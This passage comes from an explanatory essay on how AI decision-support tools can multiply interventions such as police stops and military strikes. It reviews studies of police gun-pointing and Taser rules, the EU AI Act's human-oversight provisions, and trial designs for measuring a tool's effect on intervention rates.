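With AI, officers reject two in five targets instead of one in five, but approve 137 times as many strikes (10,950 instead of 80). To keep the total at 80, they would have to approve fewer than one in 200 targets. An air force might not have enough aircraft for 10,950 strikes, so the real increase could be smaller.

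As in the hypothetical air campaign described earlier, the number of wrong strikes could rise even if AI reduced the share of strikes that were wrong. If explanations raised the approval rate from 60 to 80 percent, officers would approve another 3,650 strikes a year.

The number of targets also makes it harder to stay cautious. An officer who reviews 100 targets over a year of 250 working days has two and a half days for each. Reviewing 50 in an eight-hour day leaves less than ten minutes per target, and the officer may no longer have time to find the reasons for rejecting two in five.

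## Rules and tests that keep intervention in check

Even careful operators can intervene far more often when a tool brings them more cases, so an organization that cares about the total number of interventions may also need rules. Police departments often change a rule while officers keep the same weapons, so researchers can study the rule's effect on its own.

### A report for every pointed gun

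Some US police departments require officers to file a report whenever they point a gun at someone, even if they don't fire. In the threshold formula, the paperwork raises k, the burden of acting. With the harsh tool from the first example, raising k from 2 to 3 moves the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. Out of 1,000 encounters, wrong interventions fall from 20 to 5, but warranted ones also fall from 180 to 95. Supervisors can target the rule better by reading the reports and following up on the bad ones, because follow-up mainly penalizes wrongful pointing.

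Jennings and Rubado (2017), in *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, found that departments with such a rule had significantly lower rates of fatal police shootings. They used 5,141 shootings from 2000 to 2015 by more than 1,100 city and county departments, according to their article on the political science site Good Authority. About 46 percent of departments had the rule in 2013. They estimate that at least 40 fewer people would have died if the ten departments with the highest death rates had also had it. They found no link between the rule and the number of officers killed.

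They also stress that the association doesn't show that the rule caused the lower death rates. Departments that adopt it may be better run in other ways. The timing is also a problem, because the data on rules come from a 2013 survey while the deaths go back to 2000. The police in Norwich, Connecticut, for example, added the requirement around 2009, so a similar department would be counted as having the rule for nine years when it didn't.

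*Can police shootings be reduced* (Shjarback, 2021) examined the effect of a reporting rule that took effect in Dallas on January 1, 2013. According to the researchers' summary, reprinted on the blog Grits for Breakfast (2021), Dallas police shot at people an average of 15.3 times a year in the ten years before the rule and 13.0 times a year in the six years after it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The researchers did find a statistically significant decline, but it began in late 2015, almost three years after the rule took effect. American policing changed in other ways during those years, especially after the 2014 shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, and the study covered only Dallas.

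The more convincing result is that mistakes became less common. Among shootings in which the person had a gun or the officer thought so, the share in which the officer had mistaken something else for a gun fell from 18 to 4 percent. The drop is probably too large to be due to chance, although the 4 percent represents at most about three shootings. Officer injuries did not rise. The researchers suggest that when officers point their guns less often, they take more time to see what a person is holding.

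Neither study measured how often officers pointed their guns, and departments without the rule usually have no count for comparison. According to WTTW News' *The Number of Times CPD Officers Pointed Their Guns at People* (2025), Chicago officers pointed guns at people 4,209 times in 2024, nearly 44 percent more than in 2022, even though the department had been documenting each case since 2020. In more than half of the 2024 cases, the person had no gun. Reported force of all kinds rose 47 percent in one year, and court-appointed monitors were trying to find out whether fuller reporting explained the increase.

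Chicago's reviewers had fallen far behind on the reports. When they flagged policy violations in use-of-force reports, supervisors corrected the officer only 3 percent of the time. The department told a judge that it had documented no unjustified gun pointing. Officers therefore had little to fear from a report except the time it took to file. Pointing might have risen even more without the rule, but Chicago's experience is a reason not to assume that a reporting rule works when few reports have consequences.

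### Strict and permissive Taser policies

A rule can also limit when officers may use a weapon. *Police Use of Less Lethal Force* (2017) compared 3,340 force incidents in three US agencies and found that officers under the strictest policy used force less readily. But the agencies may have differed in more than policy, and the study left out encounters that ended without force.

Strict Taser policies may have drawbacks. *The Influence of Agency Policies on Conducted Energy Device Use*, based on a nationally representative sample of agencies, found that agencies with looser Taser policies used Tasers more but had fewer fatal shootings. The researchers say their design rules out causal claims. *Do Changes in TASER Use Policy Affect Police Officer Injury Rates?* found that officers' injuries in Dallas rose modestly after the department tightened its Taser policy in 2005, though the size of the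 change varied between patrol divisions.

A 2016 court ruling gave researchers a sharper change to study. Police in Pinehurst, North Carolina, had tried to return Ronald Armstrong, who had schizophrenia, to a hospital he had left. When he wrapped himself around a signpost, an officer shocked him with a Taser five times in about two minutes. Armstrong died soon afterward. The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers five states, ruled that the force was excessive. According to NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, the decision effectively banned Taser use unless someone was in immediate danger.

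Boehme, Martin and Kaminski (2022), in *Evaluating the 4th Circuit’s decision to limit officer use of Tasers*, used an interrupted time series to test whether trends in force and injuries changed when the court ruled. After the ruling, officers used Tasers and threatened people with them less often, but threatened people with guns more often. Fewer suspects were hurt. Officers fired guns too rarely in these data for the researchers to analyze shootings.

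A second study did examine shootings and found that they increased in the five states while weekly shootings fell in comparison states (Boehme, Kaminski and Leasure, 2022, *A comparative interrupted time-series assessing the impact of the Armstrong decision*). The increase was 2.90 shootings a month, or about 35 a year. The data begin only two years before the ruling, so it is hard to tell whether the two groups' trends were already different.

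Michael Ranalli, a lawyer and former police chief, finds the explanation puzzling. He points out in *Policy or Training?* that an officer in enough danger to shoot lawfully can still use a Taser under the ruling. He blames agencies for overreacting, since some took Tasers away altogether, and thinks better training would have prevented this. Ranalli works for Lexipol, a company that sells policies and training to police, but his point about the law is sound. If the ruling did lead to more shootings, it was probably because of how agencies and officers interpreted it.

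Gun-pointing rules and Taser limits may have opposite effects on how hard officers intervene. A rule that discourages officers from drawing guns leaves milder options open, but a limit on Tasers can leave them with only their hands or a gun. An organization that restricts a mild tool needs to check what operators use instead.

### When the rule makes no difference

In *Examining the Impact of Police Use of Force Policy Characteristics*, Shelfer (2024) compared 114 large city police departments and found no sign that those with stricter policies used less force per 1,000 arrests. He scored each policy on eight recommendations from the campaign group Campaign Zero, such as banning chokeholds and requiring officers to report threats of force. The sample was too small to detect small effects. A department that requires more reporting may also record more force, which would hide some of the benefit.

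Leadership may matter as much as the wording of a rule. Shelfer describes how shootings rose after Philadelphia restricted deadly force in 1973 under Mayor Frank Rizzo, who favored rough policing. The city dropped the rule a year later. When a reform-minded police commissioner brought it back after Rizzo left office, shootings fell and stayed lower through the 1980s. Officers in several body-camera trials also ignored the rules on when to record.

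*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 studies of American police reforms. Force was 11 percent lower with a reform than without, but the confidence interval ran from a 25 percent fall to a 5 percent rise. More than half of the studies tested body cameras, so the average is weak evidence about written rules. Some of the evidence for training is stronger. In one randomized trial that Shelfer cites, force incidents fell by 26 percent and officer injuries by 36 percent after officers learned to calm encounters down. Unlike Chicago's Taser retraining, that trial could separate the effect of training from other changes.

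### What the rules on AI demand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency called automation bias. High-risk uses include remote face recognition and some software that helps police assess a person's risk of offending. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as policing. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

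One part of Article 14 could directly reduce interventions by requiring two people to separately confirm a remote face match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police on the grounds that this is disproportionate. Another article requires public bodies to describe how often they intend to use a high-risk system and what harm it might do, but they don't have to estimate how many more people they will stop or detain as a result.

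The main international text on military AI, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, has a similar focus. It is not legally binding, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Its clause on training, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, urges states to teach personnel what their systems can and cannot do and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". A 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against automation bias. None of these provisions limits how many strikes an army may carry out with AI. Training that helps officers understand AI better could even raise the number if it makes them less reluctant to follow sound advice.

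Suppose the guards in a large store follow rules like these perfectly. They know what their camera software can do, check each alert themselves and override it freely. The software simply brings them twice as many suspicious incidents, with the same mix of thieves and innocent customers:

| Per month | Guards alone | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious incidents noticed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Thefts among them | 100 | 200 |
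| Thieves stopped | 80 | 160 |
| Innocent customers stopped | 45 | 90 |
| Share of stops that are wrong | 36% | 36% |

In both columns, the guards stop 80 percent of the thieves and 5 percent of the innocent customers they notice. Their accuracy hasn't changed and none shows automation bias, but wrongful stops double. Catching another 80 thieves a month may or may not be worth stopping another 45 innocent people, and the store's managers will weigh that tradeoff only if they count the stops.

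A rise in guards' stops past a set level could trigger a review. A fixed monthly ceiling on stops would be stricter, and it would push guards to use the software to choose better whom to stop rather than to stop more people, much as limited staffing did in the Colorado child-protection trial. But guards who reached the ceiling would have to ignore real thefts for the rest of the month.

### Stricter limits on AI-assisted strikes

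The current ban on excessive civilian harm leaves commanders wide discretion. Shereshevsky and Shany's proposals address both how many people strikes kill and how many strikes there are. One would presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets.

A threshold for each strike limits how many civilians that strike may kill, but not how many die in total. If the limit were five civilian deaths, an army could carry out 1,000 strikes that each killed two civilians without reaching it. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would also reduce the number of strikes, as long as commanders didn't stretch the category. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the category would be hard to define. He also warns that the defending side might place more of its fighters and equipment among civilians, since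 they would now be better protected there.

Defining an AI-assisted strike would be difficult too. Even when an analyst finds the target, software may have sorted the images, translated the intercepted calls or suggested the weapon. A narrow definition would let an army avoid the limit by having a person put forward the software's suggestion. A broad one would cover almost every planned strike, so it might be simpler to tighten the rule for all of them.

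### Testing a tool before relying on it

An organization can measure how a tool changes its own intervention rate. To get a baseline, the store could log every stop for three months before it installs the tool. The log should include how long each stop lasted, whether guards used force and what they found.

For the next three months, the software would run without anyone seeing its alerts. This silent phase shows which flagged people guards would have stopped anyway. If guards stop 50 of 500 people flagged during this phase, and later stop 150 of 500 similar people when they can see the alerts, about 100 of the 150 stops are added interventions. During the silent phase, however, nobody responds to correct alerts. If alerts might involve guns, someone outside the test should monitor them and pass on the urgent ones, even though this makes the comparison less reliable.

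The store would then switch the alerts on for randomly chosen shifts. An organization whose operators handle one case at a time, such as a content platform, could randomize cases instead. Both should count all interventions, including those on people the software didn't flag, because operators may shift their attention from one group to another. To find missed cases, reviewers could watch a random sample of footage from both kinds of shift without knowing whether the alerts were on.

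Smaller effects take longer to detect. With 45 wrongful stops a month and alerts on for half the shifts, the store would probably detect a doubling within about a month. It would need about nine months to detect a 30 percent rise and about six years to detect a 10 percent rise. A small organization may have to pool its results with others that use the same tool.

### Why an early result can mislead

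Operators also change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this. They distinguish several effects, which are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose these are the stops that guards with different experience would make in the sixth month:

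| Guards' experience with the software | Stops per 100 shifts |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 50 |
| Using it for the first time | 45 |
| Used it throughout | 65 |
| Used it until now, then lost it | 58 |

The immediate effect is a fall of 5, perhaps because guards distrust alerts they have never seen before. The habituation effect, the difference between a first-time user and an experienced one, is a rise of 20. The two add up to the global effect, a rise of 15 compared with never having the software. The skilling effect, the change that remains when experienced users lose the tool, is a rise of 8.

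A one-week trial would show the software reducing stops by 5, and the store might install it for that reason. A long trial that switches alerts on and off for the same guards would also mislead, because effects would carry over between shifts with and without alerts. By the end, the comparison would be roughly 65 stops against 58, a difference of less than half the true increase.

The Wisconsin bail trial used this kind of design with a single judge. The researchers looked for signs that seeing scores in earlier cases had affected the judge's later decisions and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak.

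Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some operators have the tool throughout, others never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at staggered dates. Comparing the groups month by month separates the four effects, including growing trust, fatigue from alerts and learning when the tool is right. In their simulations, the estimates are less precise than those from simpler designs, so the trial may need more people.

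Their method assumes that each operator responds only to their own experience with the tool, which is doubtful for guards or police officers who work together. In the City of London Taser trial, use of force also rose among colleagues who carried no Taser. Where operators share shifts, assigning whole teams or sites, rather than individual operators, would be safer.

The method also assumes that the software stays the same during the trial. But vendors update their models and managers change cutoffs, and either can suddenly alter the number of interventions. If the store keeps a few randomly chosen sites without alerts after the trial, it can still measure the effect of the next version.
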